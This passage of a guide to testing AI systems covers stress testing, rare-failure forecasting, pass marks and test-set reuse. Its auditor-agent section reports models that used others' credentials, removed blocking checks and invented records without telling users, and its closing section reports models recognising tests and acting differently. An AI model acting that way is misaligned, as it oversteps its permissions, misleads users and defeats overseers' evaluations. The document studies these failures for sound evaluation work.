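The researchers tested the method on a classifier that guesses gender from computer-generated faces. They let 31 quantities vary, such as the share of older women who are bald, and limited the overall size of the shift to 2 on the log-odds scale. The worst shift it found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one example, the shift raised baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%, along with other changes, and none of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. Because the faces were synthetic, the researchers could check the predictions by generating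 new ones, which a hospital can't do so easily.

The method covers only changes in recorded attributes. It can represent a larger share of images from portable scanners, but not a new portable scanner whose images look different. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result can create false confidence if the list of shifts leaves out an important one.

### Extending a measured trend

A severity curve plots a model's error rate against the strength of a condition. Engineers measure the first few points and may extend the curve to strengths they have not tested. Suppose they blur fixed-scanner images by 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels, and model A has error rates of 5%, 5.5%, 7% and 9.5%. A straight line through the first two points predicts an error rate of 7% at a blur of 4 pixels, while a line through the last two predicts 12%.

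In Thams and colleagues' results, accuracy also falls faster than linearly as the shift grows. A shift of size 2 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so a linear trend would give a drop of about 15 points at size 8. They report an average drop of 23% at that size.

The engineers do not need to extrapolate for blur, because they can blur the images by 4 pixels and measure the result. Extrapolation is useful for conditions that nobody can produce yet, such as ten years of wear on a scanner's detector. Even then, the hospital should treat the extrapolated figure as a reason to monitor ageing scanners, not as an error rate.

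### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Some failures arise from a sequence of events, such as two aircraft turning, climbing and receiving instructions in an order that no log contains. Engineers can run random simulations and wait for an accident, but a safe system may go through millions of runs without one. They can also search for an accident directly, but this often produces useless examples, such as an oncoming car swerving into a self-driving car's lane too late for the software to avoid a crash.

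Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define it, the search chooses disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …,

on condition that the final state is a failure. Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, and p is the probability of the disturbance in that state.

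A reinforcement-learning program runs the search, learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances reduce its total reward more. At the end it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing. The penalty guides the search towards near misses before it has found any failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

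Lee and colleagues applied this search to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

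In several of the examples, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, so the instruction sent the pilot the wrong way. Some three-aircraft encounters ended with all three aircraft following the same climb instruction, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The 18% near-collision rate is high because the search was designed to cause near-collisions, so it is not an accident rate. When other researchers ran about six million random encounters with a later prototype, near-collisions occurred in roughly one in 5,700, about a thousandth of the search's rate.

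The method depends on realistic probabilities for the disturbances. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, so sudden swerves towards another aircraft were more common in the simulation than they are in reality. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It used deep reinforcement learning instead of the original tree search, and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less computation.

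A company could apply the same idea to a language-model agent that issues refunds. Suppose the agent pays twice if the payment service times out on two consecutive attempts, or if a customer repeats a request in different words. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of timing out, the first failure has a probability of one in 10,000. The second has a probability of one in 50 if 2% of customers repeat their requests this way. The search would favour the second failure, which engineers should normally repair first.

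### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A language model can answer thousands of test prompts without a serious failure and still fail after release, because it then receives far more prompts. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from a much smaller sample.

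The forecasting method relies on the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour in one response. A prompt that produces it once in 10,000 responses will almost certainly look safe if testers run it once, but a precise estimate of its probability is still useful.

1. Draw a sample of prompts from the kind expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
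3. Take the ten prompts with the highest p, convert each p to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of n, where one prompt in n has a probability at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer, one prompt in 10,000 should reach about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%), and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%). This forecast is possible even if none of the 1,000 tested prompts ever produced a failure.

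To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without repeated sampling. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

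The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for these misuse tests when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake here, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

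A model can give the same instructions in many ways, so testing for a single sentence misses the other versions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt's probability would exceed 50%. Rare behaviour takes many samples to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, then correcting for the steering with importance sampling.

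The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the sampled ones and only become more numerous. Attackers who change their methods after a failed attempt break that assumption. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, while popular services receive billions. A company could use such a forecast to decide whether a behaviour needs a safeguard before release, but a low forecast doesn't prove that no safeguard is needed.

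### Auditor agents

Automated auditors look for failures without waiting for users or sampling from their prompts. In December 2026, OpenAI compared this approach with two others it uses to check whether models behave as intended.

| Approach | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing model versions on known problems | Cover known problems in chosen settings |
| Observing training and use | Finding what happens in real tasks | Rare failures take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss them |
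| Auditor agents | Finding rare failures, or ones too dangerous to wait for | Findings do not give a rate in use |

An auditor agent is a language model with a large computing budget and instructions to make another model misbehave. It changes the task or the model's environment, then adapts its next attempt to the response. OpenAI's auditor agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. The company confirms such findings and turns them into fixed tests when its existing tests have missed the problem.

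Like other debug tests, audits do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. The Ukrainian news outlet RBC-Ukraine reports in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* that the results also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Doubling an auditor's budget may double the number of failures found, even if the model and its users stay the same. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

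A team can still estimate how often a behavior occurs if it can describe the condition that triggers it. For example, an auditor might find that an agent borrows a colleague's password when its own access expires during a task. In the team's logs, access expires in three of every 10,000 tasks. The team then runs the agent on 500 typical tasks in which access expires, and it borrows a password in 100 of them. The estimated rate of password borrowing is 0.0003 × 20%, or six in 100,000 tasks. If the logs contained no expiries, the team would have to estimate their frequency another way, for instance from the company's plans for a new security policy.

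### Choosing how severe a test should be

A test that is too mild misses hazards, and one that is too extreme fails every model. Monitoring data can help set a sensible range. Suppose the highest weekly portable share in three years of the hospital's records is 10%. Any test below that level is too mild, since the hospital has already seen worse. Testing only up to 10% is also risky because, if the years are alike and independent, the next one has a one-in-four chance of exceeding that level.

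The hospital can test conditions missing from its logs by working out the effects of specific events. Suppose it has four equally busy fixed scanners, and when one fails, staff postpone half of that scanner's images and take the other half with portable scanners. The table includes model B, the hypothetical replacement from the earlier comparison.

| Condition | Portable share | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
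|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 4% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| Busiest week on record | 10% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| One fixed scanner fails | 18% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Two fixed scanners fail | 37% | 10.5% | 6.7% |

The last row is a useful test because it is plausible and the two models get different results on it. By contrast, both models would be wrong on every image in the worst 5% chosen using every detail. When all the candidates fail a test, the team should ask whether the condition could occur. If it could, the hospital should keep the test, and it may be right to stop using any model under that condition.

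The severity of the consequences matters as well as the error rate. With two scanners out of service, the hospital would take only 7,600 images that week, and model A would make 800 errors. That is about the most staff could correct, which was the original reason for the 8% limit. But 560 of the errors would be on portable images, up from 80 in a normal week. Even if two scanners fail together only once in ten years, the hospital needs a plan for patients who have portable images, such as having a radiologist read every one of those images first.

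These figures again assume that model A stays wrong on 20% of portable images. But when a fixed scanner breaks down, many of the extra portable images will come from patients who can walk, and those images may be easier to read. The hospital could check this on the next planned maintenance day by labelling the portable images of patients who would normally have used the fixed scanner.

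## Setting pass marks and keeping the suite valid

The hospital has written requirements, tests based on past incidents and an audit of ordinary images. It still has to decide which results would stop a new version of model A, the invented pneumonia classifier, from reaching patients. It should set these pass marks before running the tests, because a team that has seen a score just over the limit will be tempted to move the limit.

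### Three kinds of release rule

An absolute limit blocks any version whose error rate exceeds a fixed figure, such as the hospital's 8%. A no-worse-than-before rule blocks any version that does worse than the current one on the same cases. Zero tolerance blocks a release after one confirmed instance of a named failure, such as attaching a result to the wrong patient.

A release decision usually needs all three rules. Model A could worsen from 5.6% to 7.9% without breaking the absolute limit. A no-worse rule would catch that, but if it allows half a point of slack per release, the model could still lose five points over ten releases. Neither rule would catch a single result attached to the wrong patient among 10,000 readings.

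GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, published in August 2026, describes a release rule for a language-model system that filters false alarms from a scanner for leaked passwords and keys. The goal was fewer false alarms, but a version could advance only if the drop in recall, the share of real secrets still reported, stayed within a limit set beforehand. It also had to be fast, cheap and reliable enough. A single weighted score would have let a large cut in false alarms make up for missed secrets. GitHub reports 95% fewer false alarms on its test data with the drop in recall within the limit, but gives neither the recall figure nor the limit.

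*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes limits on weighted failures per 1,000 requests for each type of use: one for decisions such as medical triage, five for customer-facing systems, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three and a high-severity failure as two.

A limit on the failure rate can't replace zero tolerance for the worst failures. In Bajaj's example, a credit system handles 100,000 requests and has one critical and one high-severity failure. Bajaj says this uses 50% of the failure budget, but the paper's formula gives 5%. By that formula, the system could have 33 critical failures in 100,000 requests without exceeding its budget.

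The zero-tolerance list should be short, and a person should confirm each reported failure. If an automatic grader wrongly reports a severe failure in one answer per 1,000, a run of 20,000 answers will produce about 20 false reports, and no version will pass.

### Cases that a better version breaks

Suppose engineers run version 3.1 of model A and its replacement, version 3.2, on the same 2,000 images.

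| | 3.2 right | 3.2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 right | 1,858 | 30 |
| 3.1 wrong | 50 | 62 |

The error rate falls from 5.6% to 4.6%. Only the 80 images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help compare them. If the versions were equally good, those images would split about evenly, and a gap as large as 50 to 30 would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the engineers had tested the versions on two separate sets of 2,000 images, the same error rates would have been weaker evidence, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

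Suppose 12 of the 30 newly broken images are portable images, and 3.2 fixes only two portable images that 3.1 got wrong. Errors on the 80 portable images then rise from 16 to 26, or from 20% to 32.5%, while the error rate on the other images falls from 5% to 3.4%. A rule based only on the average would approve 3.2 even though it is much worse for the hospital's sickest patients.

New errors can also do more harm than old ones because staff have adapted to the old ones. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, cites earlier work noting that a more accurate model may not be more compatible with the system around it. If radiologists have learned to trust model A on fixed-scanner images, they may miss new errors on those images.

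A rule that a retrained model must pass every case the previous model passed would block almost every retrained model. The hospital could instead require that no important slice gets worse by more than a stated margin, and have a radiologist review every image that the previous model got right and the new one gets wrong. Engineers also need to know which change made a version fail. GitHub's team changed one major thing at a time, such as the prompt or the model, and recorded the versions used in every run.

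### How many cases a pass needs

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs enough cases that a model failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 cases with no failures. For any small failure rate p, the number needed is about 3/p. If the team allows some failures, it needs more cases for the same confidence.

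| Limit to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 cases | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These minimums protect patients from a bad model, but they also reject many good ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 cases. After a failed attempt, the team might draw another 299 cases and try again. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such attempts, so the team should also set the number of attempts in advance.

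The hospital's second requirement is that model A miss at most 10% of pneumonia cases on portable images. With 29 cases, the model would have to find every one to pass. With 200 cases, it could miss up to 12, and a model with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time. If 40 patients a week have pneumonia on a portable image, collecting 200 cases takes five weeks.

The calculation applies only to cases drawn at random from the conditions that the requirement covers, not to a set chosen for its difficulty.

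### Why variants do not count as separate cases

Suppose an assistant refunds a customer twice after a payment times out, and engineers write 299 variants of the case with different names, amounts and wording. After they repair the timeout fault, all the variants pass. The run shows that the repair works on one kind of timeout. Because the variants share a cause and tend to pass or fail together, it doesn't show that fewer than 1% of refunds go wrong.

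For groups of equal size, statisticians estimate how many independent cases a set is worth with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variants per incident and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident. If 300 cases come from 10 incidents with 30 variants each, and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 19 independent cases. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 77. The same applies to several X-rays of one patient, or repeated responses to one prompt.

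Teams should report how many separate incidents a version passed as well as how many cases. More variants of an incident help engineers find where a fault starts and stops occurring, but only more incidents, or more random cases, support a claim about the overall rate.

### Wear from repeated use

A test set becomes less informative as engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 candidates that all have a true error rate of 5%, and test them on the same 300 cases. Each measured rate has a standard error of

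√(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

If all 20 candidates have a true error rate of 5% and their results are independent and roughly normal, the lowest measured rate will on average be 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. With a standard error of 1.26 percentage points, that is about 5 − 1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.6%. The engineers would report about eight errors instead of the expected 15, although no candidate is better than the others. With a pass mark of 3%, at least one of the 20 would pass about three times in four.

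The problem gets worse when engineers use each result to decide what to try next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 20,000 artificial examples, half for training and half held out. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label, all chosen at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, because the analyst had used that half to pick the attributes and it was no longer an independent test.

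Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between engineers and the held-out data.

1. The engineers submit a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two figures agree within a threshold, blurred by a little random noise, it returns the training figure. The engineers learn only that the two agree.
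4. If they disagree, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result. But the mathematical guarantee requires far more data than a hospital has. Under the theorem's constants, keeping 100 answers within two percentage points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten takes about 345 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues used less strict settings in their experiment.

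A second algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt to a small suite. It answers only yes or no and limits how many times it may report a problem. Suppose engineers have asked nine questions and received at most two reports of a problem. There are only 46 possible patterns of such answers, so the chance that the next answer is wrong is at most 46 times the chance with fresh data. If the chance with fresh data is one in 100,000, the bound is still below 0.05%.

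In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used a similar principle to design a leaderboard that updates a competitor's score only after a clear improvement. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later found that the Ladder could still overfit severely when the test sample was small, so a hospital with 300 cases shouldn't rely on it.

### How large the problem is in practice

In practice, reusing a test set often causes much milder overfitting than in the random-label experiment. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they trained 30 models with different settings, then chose one by its validation score and one by its test score. They measured overfitting as the extra test accuracy gained by choosing on the test score.

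The two methods chose equally accurate models in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in 13% on a paraphrase task with far less data. On the image tasks, the average gain from choosing on the test set was about half the normal variation between runs. On the paraphrase task, the gain slightly exceeded that variation for four of eight model designs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but a model tuned this way had an unfair advantage over one that was not.

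Fregonara and colleagues also summarise work on new test sets for two long-reused benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. Reuse probably did so little harm partly because models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions. Their scores then rise and fall together, so luck inflates the best score less than in the example with 20 independent candidates.

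Competition data support the same conclusion. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data and decides the winner on another. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from a contest with 3,600 cases in the visible part and 8,400 in the hidden part. The leading entries did slightly worse on the visible part than on the hidden part, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests where the two scores diverged considerably, but these were chosen for their large gaps.

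Language-model teams can try hundreds of prompts in a day. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for 11 models on maths and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference. In 23 of 44 comparisons of maths prompts found by random search, these scores led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompts beat the default.

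Much of that gap comes from the reference, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge. It averages the shortlisted prompts, giving better ones only slightly more weight. If two prompts score 39% and 35%, the first gets 51% of the weight and the second gets 49%. A company would just use the better prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the best prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half, over repeated splits. This gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than reporting the best score directly, and that difference is a fairer estimate of how much of the gap is due to luck.

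This evidence suggests that the hospital doesn't need to discard a test set every time it looks at the results. But its set is small, and reuse is a bigger problem for small sets. The standard error of a 5% error rate is 1.26 percentage points with 300 cases and 0.22 with 10,000. A team choosing between versions that score half a point apart should confirm the better result on fresh cases.

### Keeping the suite usable

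The safest arrangement is to divide the suite by purpose. An invented plan for model A might look like this.

| Part | Contents | What engineers see | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working set | Incidents that engineers may study and train on | Everything | Repairing faults |
| Fixed core | 2,000 random images with confirmed diagnoses | Totals for each slice | Comparing versions over the years |
| Rolling part | Last quarter's incidents and a new random sample | Everything, after the release decision | Finding new failures |
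| Sealed set | 1,000 random images and 50 incidents | Pass or fail for each requirement | Final check before release |

Training incidents must stay separate from test incidents. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how misleading a score can be without this separation. Small models were deliberately overfitted to public benchmarks, and one scored 93.8% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the best model on the leaderboard had 80.9%. The team should divide the data by incident and by patient, not by individual case. If 15 variants of a refund failure go into training and 15 into the tests, the model may pass by recognising the incident.

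The sealed set needs a custodian outside the development team and a limit on how often it is used. Even a hidden set leaks a little information each time its custodian reports a score. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The hospital could replace its sealed set after ten uses and move the old cases into the working set.

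A fixed core makes results comparable over time but gradually stops resembling current traffic. The rolling part stays current, but because its cases change, its scores are hard to compare between quarters. If staff add incidents that version 3.1 failed, that version's score on the rolling part will fall even though the model has not changed. The team should run both the old and new versions on each batch and judge them mainly on the random sample, since the incidents are biased against the version that failed them. When the hospital replaces the core, it should run one version on both the old and new cores. If its error rate is 4.6% on the old core and 6.1% on the new one, the difference comes from the cases.

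The team should remove a case if its condition can no longer occur, if its correct answer has changed, as when a new policy changes the answers to refund questions, or if it has leaked into training data. Cases that turn out to have wrong labels should be corrected. The team shouldn't retire a case just because every recent version passes it, because a later version may fail it again. If running such cases takes too much time or compute, the team can run them only before major releases. Archiving each removed case with the reason for its removal makes it harder to hide failures by deleting them.

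### What engineering teams do

Teams were using live failures to update their tests before language models became common products. Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* and cite ten who described analysing live failures and updating their validation data to prevent a repeat. In one team, three people met weekly to review a queue of failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar data. In higher-stakes fields such as self-driving cars, companies set up separate teams to manage this work.

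Seven interviewees recalled bugs caused by colleagues using different standards for a successful evaluation. The interviews describe what engineers did, but they don't show whether teams that updated their tests had fewer failures. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* also reports that participants found it hard to collect failure modes and the right metric for each.

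In more recent accounts of their own work, GitHub and Dropbox describe a stricter routine. GitHub's team reran its evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, model, inputs or surrounding software. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* says that every update to the company's assistant had to pass testing before engineers could merge it into the product.

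### Errors in the grader

A pass mark is only as reliable as the grader that applies it. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, and human reviewers judge 50 of them wrong. An automatic grader fails 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 19 of the 950 good ones. It agrees with the reviewers 97% of the time, but a grader that passed every answer would agree 95% of the time.

The team should instead measure the share of real failures that the grader catches, c, and the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, f. Here c is 80% and f is 2%, and the grader reports a failure rate of 5.9%. The true rate is

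(reported rate − f) / (c − f) = (5.9% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 5%.

If the next version's true rate is 3%, the grader's measured rate will be about 4.3%, so a 40% improvement will look like one of about 25%. The correction works only if c and f stay the same. If the new version's mistakes are more fluent, the grader may miss more of them, so people need to label some answers from each version. The labeled answers also need to include enough real failures, because with only 50, an estimate of 80% for c has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

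GitHub treats a language-model grader's verdict as another prediction. People review cases where the grader has low confidence, disagrees with the existing label or could do serious harm if it is wrong. They also sample its confident verdicts, because it may be consistently mistaken. Labels from production can be wrong too. A developer may dismiss an alert about a leaked password because the alert was false, or because the password was real and has since been changed.

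Reviewers' criteria also shift. A reviewer who accepted replies without a deadline in the first 50 answers may start failing them after reading 200. The reviewer may be right, but the failure rate will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. When the team changes a criterion, it should apply the new version to the old model's stored answers before comparing models. Commey's extraction results reversed after he adopted a stricter rule, which suggests how much a change in criteria can matter.

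A failing system can produce measurements that look the same as a working system's, with no other signal to reveal the problem. Bajaj calls this "evaluation blindness". Of the 36 public incidents collected in the paper, 19 were silent, meaning that an audit, a manual review or a complaint revealed them instead of an alert. The median time to detection was 720 hours for failures in the evaluation itself.

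These figures are weak evidence of how common silent faults are. The 720-hour figure comes from only five incidents, and all evaluation failures are silent by the paper's definition. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second person independently agreed on the type of failure for all 20 incidents in a sample, but that person had written a closely related paper that Bajaj cites.

Teams can still guard against such faults with little effort. The test software should stop if it has graded fewer images than the suite contains. Engineers can also plant known wrong answers in every run and check that the grader marks them wrong. Before relying on the suite, they can run it on a classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" and repair the suite if that classifier passes.

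### Regulatory duties in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance on future changes to a medical AI product, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates it to 18 August 2025 and an earlier version to 4 December 2024.

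A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Model A's manufacturer might list retraining on new portable images as a planned change and put the test sets and pass marks in the validation method. Adding a second disease would probably fall outside the plan. The guidance itself is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

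*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use it to check whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The data may come from organisations that use the system, such as the hospital. The article sets no error rate, sample size or test method, so the provider has to choose and justify them.

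A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the starting dates of many rules for high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the deferred dates among the amendment's main changes. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives them as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

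However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says that the monitoring duty in Article 72 applied to one group of regulated products from 2 August 2026. The dates might differ because, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the original proposal delayed only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. If so, a provider would have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. Model A's manufacturer should get legal advice instead of assuming that it has until 2028.

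The form of the monitoring plan has also been changing. The original text, reproduced in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, made the plan part of the product's technical documentation and required the European Commission to adopt a template by 2 February 2026. The proposed amendment would remove the requirement for a harmonised plan, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Another EU document, on the parliamentary information site IPEX, lists guidelines on post-market monitoring and on substantial modifications as still in preparation.

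## Whether test results hold in production

A pass mark protects patients only if test results carry over to real use. After a release of model A, the invented pneumonia classifier, the hospital can check this by comparing the performance it predicted from its tests with the model's actual performance.

### Ranking, direction and rate

A test can correctly predict the ranking (which version makes fewer errors on the same traffic), the direction (whether the error rate in use will rise or fall after a release) or the error rate itself, but a test that gets one of these right may still get the others wrong.

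Suppose version 3.1 is wrong on 20% of portable images and 5% of the rest, as before, and tests put a replacement, version 3.3, at 12% and 4.5%. With 4% portable images, the forecast for 3.3 is

0.04 × 12% + 0.96 × 4.5% = 4.8%,

down from 5.6%. But in the week of the release, an outbreak raises the portable share to 20%. Even if both slice rates are exactly right, the error rate in use is

0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 4.5% = 6.0%.

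The error rate rose, although it had been forecast to fall. The new version was still correctly ranked above version 3.1, which would have made more errors on the same images (8%). The hospital can see this only if it keeps running 3.1 in the background after the switch.

Tests can predict error rates closely and still rank two versions in the wrong order. If tests give the versions error rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, and the real rates are 5.3% and 5.1%, each forecast is within 0.3 percentage points, but the hospital will pick the worse version.

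A few correct predictions are weak evidence that a test suite predicts production performance. A test with no predictive value gets the direction of a change in performance right about half the time, so it will be right for five releases in a row about once in 32 tries.

### Evaluation awareness

Model A processes a test image exactly as it processes a patient's. A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it can recognize a test from the wording of the task. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

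Needham and colleagues measured how well nine models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts split evenly between the two, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. All the models labeled too many transcripts as tests.

Williams and colleagues took three measurements on GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real traffic. In the other two, monitors searched the model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and the other for "metagaming" (reasoning about how the task is overseen).

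| Source of the task | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

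The first figure ranged from 98.9% to 100% across the conventional tests. The classifier relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations contain few such signs, which is why deployment simulation had almost the same figure as real use.

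The columns differ so much because a model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. It may identify a test when asked but never consider the question while doing the task, or it may consider the question and behave the same way anyway. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, but each problem has only one correct answer, whether or not the model is being tested. The first column therefore shows how much opportunity a model has to behave differently, but gives little evidence of whether it does.

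cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the property that matters evaluation invariance: how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it treats the situation as a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, in either direction or size. Without that, a reader of the audit results cannot tell whether to adjust them up or down.

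A team can measure part of the effect with matched pairs. A shop could take 500 recorded requests to its assistant and copy each one, changing the customer's name to "Test User". If the assistant breaks the refund policy 20 times on the originals and five times on the copies, tests that contain such signs make it look safer than it is. Equal counts would be evidence only that the name has no effect, since both versions may contain other signs of a test that change the model's behavior.

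### A safety test that models failed more often than real work

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six succeeded less often in the test than in comparable production situations, the reverse of the usual worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test.

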